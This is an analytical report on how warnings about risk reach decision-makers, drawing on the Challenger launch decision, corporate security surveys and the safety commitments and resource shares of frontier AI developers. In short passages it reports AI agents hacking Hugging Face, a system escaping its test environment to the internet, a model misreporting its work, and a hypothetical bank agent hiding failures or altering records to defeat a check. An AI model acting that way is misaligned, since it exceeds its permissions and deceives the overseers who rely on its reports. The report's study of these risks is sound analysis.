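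NASA reviewed each launch at four levels. Contractors certified their own parts and reported to project managers at NASA's centres. Those managers reported to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and Aldrich reported to Jesse Moore, the head of space flight.

For months, information about the seals had not reached Aldrich. After a seal failed on a flight in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at the Marshall Space Flight Center, put a formal constraint on later launches and then waived it six times in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers. NASA required its projects to report every anomaly to Aldrich's office, but the booster project did not classify damage to the seals as an anomaly.

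On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch might be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's staff raised their concerns in a first call with Marshall. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought they wanted a delay and suggested warning Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, understood only that Thiokol had some questions that needed an answer, and he did not pass them on.

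In a second call that evening, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. The engineer Roger Boisjoly explained that more soot had leaked past the seals on the coldest flight than on any other, but he could not quantify the danger when asked. Someone pointed out that soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Mulloy rejected the engineers' reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, was "appalled" by the recommendation but said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

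Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol told NASA to go ahead. When Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke.

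Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that its rockets were ready. That night its managers were trying to prove that the rocket would fail, and they could not. Anyone who warns of a longer-term AI risk has an even harder task if leaders demand this kind of proof, because the AI system may not exist yet.

Shortly afterwards, Mulloy phoned Aldrich to say that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering parts of the boosters. He did not mention the seals, because he thought the issue belonged at his own level and was settled.

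| Who | What they knew before the launch |
|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers | The test results, the damage on earlier flights and the arguments for delay |
| Mulloy, booster project manager | The engineers' case and Thiokol's final advice to launch, but not what was said in the private discussion |
| William Lucas, director of Marshall | That some people at Thiokol had first opposed a cold launch, and that the issue was resolved |
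| Aldrich, shuttle programme manager | The problem with the recovery ships, but not Thiokol's objections |
| Moore, head of space flight | Nothing of Thiokol's objections |

The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched if the decision-makers had known all the facts. Lucas and the launch director both testified that fuller information would have changed their view. But they testified after the accident, when few people would have defended the launch. Lucas had also heard some of the facts and accepted an assurance that the problem was solved.

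Poor communication explains only part of what happened that night. Mulloy and Hardy listened to the engineers for nearly two hours and still disagreed with them, just as managers and safety researchers at AI developers sometimes disagree. The Commission also found that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice to accommodate a major customer, so incentives also influenced the decision.

NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that the Commission's account has dominated discussion of the Challenger accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent ten years studying the launch decision, disputes part of that account. According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she rejects the idea that managers knowingly overrode the engineers under schedule pressure.

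According to Vaughan, NASA gradually came to see the damaged seals as an acceptable risk because engineers kept making repairs that seemed to work and the shuttle kept coming back (Columbia Magazine, *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*). Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) reports that Vaughan also blamed the way knowledge was scattered among separate groups. If Vaughan is right, a direct channel from the engineers to Moore might have achieved less than the Commission's account implies, because Moore could have found the damage as normal as Mulloy did.

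### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. He reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the risk at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' lowest figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

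Managers often relied on the record of earlier flights, but that record gave little evidence for one estimate over the other. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. If each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would still happen 79% of the time. A bank whose agent has worked for two years without a serious incident is in a similar position, and may also have changed the model several times in that time.

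Near misses provided more information, but officials found them reassuring. On one flight, hot gas eroded a seal by a third of its radius. Tests had shown that a seal would fail only if the damage was three times as deep, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through. The bridge has not collapsed, but the beam was designed not to crack at all.

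Feynman gave two possible reasons why managers and engineers disagreed about the shuttle's safety. Managers might have exaggerated it to keep government money coming, or they might have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Better reports would help only in the second case. Feynman did not decide between the two, and the same doubt applies when a company's executives call its AI safe.

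Feynman found that the gradual weakening of standards elsewhere at NASA had not affected the shuttle's flight software. An independent team tested the software as a demanding customer would and investigated every error closely. However, managers had recently suggested cutting the tests to save money.

### What security chiefs and directors report

In the study of 663 security chiefs by IANS and its partners, 95% updated their boards regularly, but only 15% took part directly in setting strategy and 10% influenced financial decisions. Boards may not understand what they hear, or they may understand it well and prefer to let the finance chief decide how much to spend.

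The study also surveyed 17 directors, too few to represent directors in general. About 14 were satisfied with what security chiefs told them about trends in regulation, but eight said reporting on AI risk needed work, and nine said the same about reporting on the impact of evolving threats.

Gartner (2025), which sells research and advice to companies, surveyed 330 non-executive directors in April and May 2025. Only 10% were strongly confident that their company's cybersecurity spending struck the right balance between protection and cost. The other 90%, whom Gartner's headline describes as lacking confidence, apparently include directors who were fairly confident. Gartner also warns that dashboards and compliance updates can confuse directors.

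In the same survey, 71% of boards wanted their companies to take more technology risk. Directors who want this may have heard the warnings and decided that moving too slowly is the greater danger. If so, clearer reports on AI risk might change how carefully the company proceeds without persuading the board to look further ahead.

*AI Impact on Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026), a report by the insurer AXIS, found that 67.1% of chief executives trusted AI tools to help make cybersecurity decisions, compared with 58.6% of security chiefs. The figures come from an October 2025 poll, paid for by AXIS, of 261 chief executives and 239 security chiefs at British and American companies.

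This gap appears only in Britain, where 49.6% of chief executives and 37.0% of security chiefs trusted the tools. In the United States the figures were 82.6% and 83.0%. Americans also made up a larger share of the chief executives polled than of the security chiefs. With equal numbers from each country in both groups, the overall gap would fall from 8.5 percentage points to about 6.

The World Economic Forum's *Preparedness paradox*, an article about the poll, reverses one of the results. The full report shows that 19.5% of chief executives and 29.7% of security chiefs did not trust AI to strengthen their defences, but the article presents these as the percentages who were confident that it would. A reader would conclude that fewer than a third of either group had any confidence in AI, when most of the chief executives did.

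Heimdal, which sells security software, surveyed 1,000 IT professionals in May 2026, half in the United States and half in Britain. *The State of AI Risk Management* (Heimdal, 2026) reports that 29% of American executives were very confident that AI risk was under control, compared with 7% of practitioners. In Britain, the figures were 18% and 11%.

Heimdal (2026) calls this a divide inside the same organisations, but its description of the survey doesn't mention matching executives with practitioners from the same company. The respondents came through an online survey service, so the executives and practitioners may have worked at different firms. If the executives were more likely to work at small companies that used little AI, for example, they could have had good reason to worry less.

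### Present risk and the next 24 months

The most useful of these surveys separates today's risk from the ability to manage later risk. In April and May 2026, IANS and Artico Search surveyed 113 security chiefs at companies that varied in industry and revenue. They published the results in August.

Security chiefs with mature AI security programmes rated their current AI risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.8 for those with immature programmes, according to Lagonsin's *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (2026). But ratings of current risk were only weakly related to how confident security chiefs were about managing AI risk over the next 24 months. In IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*, the factors linked to low risk today are almost entirely different from those linked to later confidence.

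Optimists and pessimists about the next 24 months described their organisations very differently:

| What the security chief reported | Optimists | Pessimists | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders have a fair or good understanding of AI risk | 80% | 48% | 32 |
| The company has clearly defined who owns AI governance | 74% | 40% | 34 |
| The security chief controls the AI security budget | 81% | 50% | 31 |
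| The security team uses AI effectively | 70% | 38% | 32 |
| The security team is fully staffed | 41% | 9% | 32 |

This fits the idea that organisations prepare better when their leaders understand the risk. A company can install good controls for the agents it uses today without its leaders learning much about AI, but preparing for agents it does not have yet requires someone to approve money and staff before anything has gone wrong.

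IANS says that long-term confidence comes from clear accountability, leaders who understand what is at stake, and a team with the capacity and budget to act. The survey cannot show that these factors cause confidence, because it collected all of each person's answers at the same time and did not test the effect of changing anything. Several other explanations would fit the same results.

Suppose the invented bank has a very profitable year and approves an extra $2 million to test its agents. Its security chief now controls a bigger budget, can fill the empty posts, and expects the next two years to go well. The chief may also take the approval as a sign that the leaders understand AI risk. But the profits would explain all of the answers, and the leaders might understand the risk no better than before.

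The influence could also run the other way. A capable security chief may have good reason to be confident and also be able to explain AI risk to executives and win control of a budget. Or some respondents may be cheerful and rate everything favourably. The results are some evidence against this, since cheerful people should also have rated their current risk as low, and favourable answers were barely related to low risk ratings. But security chiefs who like their employers might still praise both the leadership and the budget.

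The five gaps between pessimists and optimists are almost identical, so the survey gives little reason to single out leaders' understanding. Staff shortages and lack of control over the budget distinguish the two groups just as well. The results therefore fit the skills explanation about as well as the communication one, and low priority could account for both.

The size of each gap is also uncertain. The published accounts do not give the number of optimists and pessimists among the 113. If there were 50 of each, the true gap in leaders' understanding could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 50 points. "Fair or good" is also a broad category, grouping leaders who grasp the basics with those who understand the subject well.

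Finally, the survey measured confidence, which may be misplaced. In an earlier IANS study, only 29% of organisations had tested their AI systems by attacking them, so many security chiefs may not know how exposed they are. Two years is also a short horizon, and a security chief asked about "AI risk" may think mainly of leaks and intrusions. A follow-up with the same companies in 2028 would be more informative, because it could compare what the optimists and pessimists had experienced.

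### Who is right when confidence differs

Executives may have good reasons to be more confident than their technical staff. People whose job is to look for faults focus on the remaining faults, while executives may know about protections in other parts of the organisation. The bank's tester knows that the agent hid three failures out of 200, but the head of operations may know that another department checks every payment against the bank's own records each night and would catch those failures.

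Executives and engineers may also mean different things by "under control". An executive might mean that the bank can afford the likely losses, while an engineer might mean that nobody knows of a serious way for the system to fail. They can therefore disagree about whether an agent is under control and both be right.

The people closest to the technology are not always the most worried. In the AXIS poll, 81.9% of British security chiefs thought their company was prepared to contain a major cyberattack, compared with 70.7% of British chief executives. For *Making Sense of AI Limitations*, Übellacker (2025) interviewed seven experts in introducing AI and found that direct experience of its limits gave people more realistic expectations and more trust.

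Heimdal's survey suggests that teams worry more about AI when they can see more of how their organisation uses it. Among British teams with full visibility, 56% named data leaks as a top concern, compared with 27% of teams with none. But teams that already feared leaks were probably more likely to buy monitoring tools, so the worry may have come first.

Technical staff also disagree with one another, so a board that decides to trust its engineers may still have to choose which ones. When Feynman asked about the shuttle's main engines, engineers at the manufacturer put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000 and engineers at Marshall put it at 1 in 300. An independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

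A gap in confidence therefore does not show who is right, though for present risks an organisation can often find out. The bank can ask the head of operations and the tester when the nightly comparison last caught an error, then check the records. Heimdal recommends planning around the technical team's answer whenever the two differ. This makes sense where a check is easy and a failure would do serious damage, but a company that always followed the most worried person would launch very little.

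Nobody can check an answer about the agents of 2030 in this way. Executives' wider view also helps less with those agents, because refunds, insurance and nightly comparisons deal with losses that the bank already knows how to recognise. An agent that could alter both the records and the payment report would defeat the comparison that makes the head of operations confident. The engineers are more likely to think of this, even if they cannot say how probable it is.

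### When strategy does not reach technical staff

Decisions can also get lost on the way down from leaders to staff. *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (Moe, Berntzen and colleagues, 2026) is a study of TV 2, a Nordic media company with about 1,000 employees, based on interviews with 17 people and an internal survey with 260 responses. The company had general guidelines on AI, but employees interpreted them differently and were unsure what their leaders expected.

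One team of software developers wrote its own guidelines for using AI but still could not agree on which uses were acceptable. After a fault in a live system was linked to AI-written code, some developers became reluctant to review code they thought a colleague had produced with AI. The team also had several ideas for experiments with AI but carried out none. The study examined AI adoption, not risk management, but a company whose staff cannot agree on how to use current tools will struggle to give them a common plan for future AI.

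People at TV 2 also wanted to hear more about failures. One interviewee said, "We do not need more best practices. We need worst-case examples." Such examples could help technical staff recognise which problems their leaders would want to know about.

If part of an instruction's meaning is lost on its way down to technical staff, they may not recognise the problems they should report back up. NASA's rules required project managers to report critical problems to Aldrich. Mulloy knew the reporting system but judged that the seals were not a critical problem. Similarly, the bank's directors might decide that an agent must never add a new payee to a customer's account. If the engineers hear only that new payees need care, they may add a confirmation button and see nothing to report.

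Sometimes the board has made no decision to pass down. In the Pulse survey, 55% of security leaders said their board had never formally defined how much cyber risk the organisation would accept, and another 27% said it had done so only in general terms. Half said their board had made no explicit decision in the past year to accept, reduce or transfer a cyber risk. Pulse's chief executive, Mike Armistead, argues that better presentations cannot solve this, because a security chief has nothing to measure the company's position against. His company stands to gain if security chiefs look for new tools instead of coaching, but his argument also applies to the bank's tester. Unless the directors have said how many hidden failures they would tolerate, the tester has to guess whether three in 200 is worth the directors' time.

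## How do AI developers that warn of long-term danger divide their resources?

Executives at frontier developers know about longer-term AI risk, and several have warned the public about it. In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to use it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that a one-in-ten chance of AI wiping out humanity this decade would be "unacceptable", according to the Hindustan Times article *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

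Frontier developers also employ many of the leading specialists, so if a lack of skills or poor communication were the main obstacle, we would expect them to give longer-term risk a large share of their staff, computing power and time. This test is imperfect, because nobody has established how much is enough and some safety work may need few resources.

### How many people work on safety

The best-known count of safety staff is an estimate by Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4% at most. A Bloomberg columnist asked for the estimate after the four companies declined to provide figures, and reported it in a March 2026 column carried by Mint.

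Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for signs of safety work, so it probably missed people who say little about their jobs online. But it also counted fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report security faults. Its definition of safety included security and protecting users' mental health, so perhaps only some of the 373 people it counted worked on dangers such as loss of control.

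OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, but none offered another number. xAI did not reply. Anthropic said that safety was part of every key team's work and that the estimate of 119 safety staff at the company "materially understates" the true figure. The objection is fair because an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is working on both safety and the product. But even if Glass.ai missed two out of every three safety staff, the true share would be only about 10%.

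Headcount is also a poor guide to results, because a small team can do important work. The columnist points out that one person wrote most of the 84-page document on how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, and that about a dozen people did most of the protein research that won DeepMind's Demis Hassabis a Nobel Prize. The columnist sees this as evidence that companies get a lot of publicity from small humanitarian efforts.

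### What Anthropic's 6% measures

Computing power may be a better measure of priorities than headcount, because developers are short of it. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a new safety team, Superalignment. Within a year, both its leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

In September 2026, Anthropic released figures on its own use of computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. Press accounts of the figures differ, but Scripps News gave the same range.

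From 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. The share was about 12% for the part of that research driven by AI itself, so it must have been below 6% for the rest. If AI-driven work used a quarter of the computing power, for example, 4% of the remaining computing power would have gone to safety.

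Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) explains that the 6% included work on making models behave as intended, studying what happens inside them and testing them. This makes "safety monitoring" too narrow a description as well.

Anthropic had some reason to call its figures conservative. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that when work helped safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work. Anthropic also pointed out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model. A safety team could therefore have all the computing power it can use and still account for a small percentage of the total.

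However, the 6% figure leaves out the computing power that serves customers. If customers used half of Anthropic's computing power, safety work got about 3% of the total. Anthropic also chose the week it measured, which ended the day before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The figure therefore mostly reflects priorities set before the event that alarmed the industry.

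The effect of giving safety research more computing power depends on where that power comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, moving computing power from capability research to safety research delays each new capability, whereas taking the same amount from customers does not. The delay gives safety researchers more time, but it also means that society is exposed for longer to the risk at each level of capability and that customers wait longer for better models.

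In Gan's main scenario, if developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from serving customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51%. A 25% chance falls to 14%. Also slowing capability research lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point, even under the best rule Gan tested. These percentages depend on assumptions about how much a given amount of research improves safety, which nobody knows. Still, the model suggests that a developer could greatly improve safety by serving customers a little less, even without slowing its capability research.

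### What Anthropic told investors

Before Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to describe its business and its risks in a prospectus. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports on a September draft. In it, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety. It described the returns on its safety investments as unclear and did not say how much it spent on them.

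Anthropic held almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz. But the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* reports that it had also promised to spend roughly $500 billion on chips and data centres, under contracts it mostly cannot cancel. Spread evenly over ten years, that is $50 billion a year, compared with revenue of $35 billion in the 12 months to September. Revenue was growing fast and reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, so Anthropic may be able to pay. But it has to keep growing, and many of its customers can leave at any time.

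This gives the company a strong reason to keep releasing models. Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' use of its products, and therefore its revenue. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". It also warned that competitors might not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, these pressures lead each team to cut safety to keep up with the others.

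The prospectus also covers AI that helps to build its successors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic acknowledged its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Yet in thezvi's reading, using AI to build better AI is the company's core business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. David Hsu, a Wharton School professor, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting "that capability could outpace safety" (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

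The long list of risks is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, because companies preparing to sell shares commonly disclose many risks, which helps protect them from lawsuits. Risks filled 93 of the public version's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX. The passages on what brings in revenue are better evidence of Anthropic's incentives. But Anthropic also told investors that it expects the market to reward reliable and secure AI.

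Shareholders will find it hard to push Anthropic towards short-term profit. Its seven co-founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and will keep it until about three years after the number of them still at the company falls below three. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that includes experts on AI safety and public policy, can elect most of the board. But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi.

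The founders can therefore miss a quarterly target without fearing for their jobs, unlike many of the finance executives that Graham and colleagues surveyed. But they still have to pay for computing power and keep customers, and outside shareholders cannot stop them if they put speed before safety.

### Promises to stop

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out numbered levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic promised to define each level, including tests to give early warning of it, before training models at the level below.

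In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under safety level 3 without having published the warning tests for level 4, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy specified which capabilities would require level 4.

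A bigger change followed in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance that the risks were under control. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi discusses criticisms of the company by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who objected to this change, to Anthropic's huge computing deals, and to a second, weaker safety framework that has no binding rules on models used only inside the company.

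Anthropic argues for acting jointly because a company that stops alone gives up its lead while its rivals carry on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or America's lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. In the same essay, Amodei says that Anthropic can persuade other companies to adopt good practices more easily if it is ahead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. These essays appeared seven and nine months after the February decision, so they may not reflect the reasons for it.

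In reply to Calvin, Amodei listed choices that had lost the company money or influence. They included delaying its Mythos model, filtering out dangerous biological requests very aggressively, refusing to sell to companies based in China and clashing with the US Department of War. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices hurt Anthropic but thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them.

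A promise to stop matters most when keeping it would be expensive, which is also when a company has the most reason to withdraw it. Anthropic may have been right that stopping alone would achieve little in 2026, but outsiders now have less reason to rely on any promise that the company can revise on its own.

Outsiders can also check a developer's reassurances. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about the danger from AI that automates AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample.

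METR later investigated more closely and estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own policy. Anthropic removed some of the findings before publication, including an analysis of what might slow the acceleration, but it had given METR the access that made this criticism possible.

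### What safety frameworks commit companies to

Anthropic's policy still scored higher than any other in the most detailed comparison of safety frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025). The paper scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

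Anthropic scored 34%, the median company 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best commitment that any of the 12 had made on each criterion.

| Area | Score from copying the best of each company | Median company | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% | 55 |
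| Reducing risks | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The gaps help to show whether developers lack knowledge or will. Nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks well, which may explain why the best score for commitments on risk analysis was only 39%. Other industries, by contrast, have used the governance methods assessed here for decades. Appointing a senior risk officer requires no scientific breakthrough, yet the median score for doing so was 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the 12 companies also scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

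Missing knowledge better explains the weak plans on loss of control. Most companies described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure them. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Several judged their own risk relative to competitors, and if every company does this, they can all lower their standards together.

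The scores measure written commitments, so a company could do good work and score badly, or score well and ignore its promises. Scoring also involved judgement, and two of the scorers, Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos, had helped to write the model framework behind the criteria. The comparison came out before Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally, and Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

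### Researchers who left

Employees who resign can describe how a developer makes decisions, although they are usually unhappier than those who stay. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Zoe Hitzig left OpenAI and warned that it was designing its models to hold users' attention even if this harmed them.

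People who give similar warnings about AI can disagree about whether to work for a developer. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. In a widely shared thread, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and said AI could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads alignment research there, put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at more than 10%.

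In the November essay, Amodei rejects the comparison with gambling because the odds are not fixed and the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI. On that view, a cautious person can do more good inside a frontier developer than outside. But the argument only works if the company lets its cautious people influence decisions, which Sharma found very difficult.

David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and oversaw safety reports on 12 major launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company. In a resignation essay quoted by thezvi, Robinson says AI developers should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with careful planning and several layers of protection. Yet Robinson could not recall any colleague with experience of keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe.

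Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct", and said that practices suited to the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, defended the company's habit of releasing models and learning from their use. Roon argued that if people now think AI is too dangerous to develop much further, they learned that from those releases.

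Frontier developers employ many people who understand AI, but Robinson's account suggests they may have few who know how to run a dangerous operation safely. This fits the skills explanation, except that OpenAI could probably have afforded to hire such people years ago. Robinson also believes that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably behave as intended, and that more money and effort alone would not solve the problem.

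In the same week, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". The three disputed that account and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of the job.

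OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared. A company can have good reasons to punish leaks, even by safety staff. But the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, which could happen even if OpenAI had applied its rules fairly.

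### Delays, pauses and staff transfers

Both companies have also delayed work for safety reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of its systems escaped a secure test environment and reached the internet, and it decided not to resume training that system. It then held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its instructions and on accurately telling users what work it had done.

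OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra delayed its progress but did not stop it. The company released a different model on 22 September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter. Still, a company that cared only about immediate sales would probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra, since rivals might have accepted its faults.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the weeks of work the company's researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, through hiring and transfers. No other major research area gained as many weeks. OpenAI did not give the starting number, so the share of its research effort that goes to safety is unknown.

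OpenAI has also helped its competitors by publishing measurements of how its models had improved during the first stage of training. It did so because it wanted developers to agree on shared safety standards. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gave rivals a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress.

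Anthropic's largest step came on 30 November, when Amodei announced voluntary actions the company had taken without waiting for others. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders.

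Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the 100 transferred employees were roughly 2% of its staff. But they were almost as many as the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai had found at the company in March. Even if that estimate was much too low, the transfer substantially increased the number of safety staff.

Amodei considers a six-week delay a significant sacrifice because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another while tests continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. The company promised to extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

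These steps go further than thezvi had expected after reading the prospectus, which seemed to show that Anthropic would not slow down alone. But Anthropic kept selling its existing models and continued smaller research projects. It will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help build a more powerful one, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Anthropic encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, and that those practices are still far from adequate.

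### Incidents, regulation or conviction?

The order of events helps to show why the companies changed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Amodei publishes an essay on the dangers of powerful AI |
| February | Anthropic drops its commitment to stop alone |
| 13–20 July | Anthropic gives safety 6% of its research computing power |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked Hugging Face |
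| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development |
| 22 September | Anthropic and OpenAI each release a new model |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses some training and holds back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces the training delay |

Understanding the danger and having experts to advise them was not enough to make executives slow down. Amodei had worked on AI risk since 2016 and described the dangers in detail in January, but Anthropic still weakened its commitments a month later.

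The incidents fit the timing better. Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security incident "that I have felt very viscerally", according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. OpenAI says its safety work grew significantly faster after it responded to the attack. Amodei says he wants to slow down because of the same attack and because AI had begun to speed up its own development.

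Anthropic says that no incident prompted its training delay in November. In a September essay, Amodei urged every developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. These statements are consistent, because the attack could have persuaded Anthropic to raise its standards in general without directly causing the delay.

Incidents may also have given executives a reason to act on what they already believed. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers, including some of the most senior executives, signed a statement in July asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Staff who are hard to replace can also influence their employers through recruitment. Amodei describes asking candidates who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest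 in the practice. Competition for staff can therefore encourage developers to be cautious, even though they are also under pressure to move quickly to win customers.

Regulation probably mattered less, at least directly. President Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules after Amodei called for them in September. No federal law forced OpenAI to hold back its model or Anthropic to delay training. The companies may still have hoped to influence future rules or avoid stricter ones. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the federal centre that tests AI models, complained that they were drawing up their own auditing standards instead of asking the centre for more oversight.

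Some critics think the companies called for caution mainly to please investors. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said the calls seemed meant to win investors over before the companies sold shares, and could help them block smaller rivals. The evidence for this is mixed. After the September calls to slow down, the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion in two days, which suggests many investors disliked the idea. The shares recovered partly because Amodei and Altman said slowing down would not mean investing less. OpenAI also gave up its plan to sell shares in 2026, citing safety.

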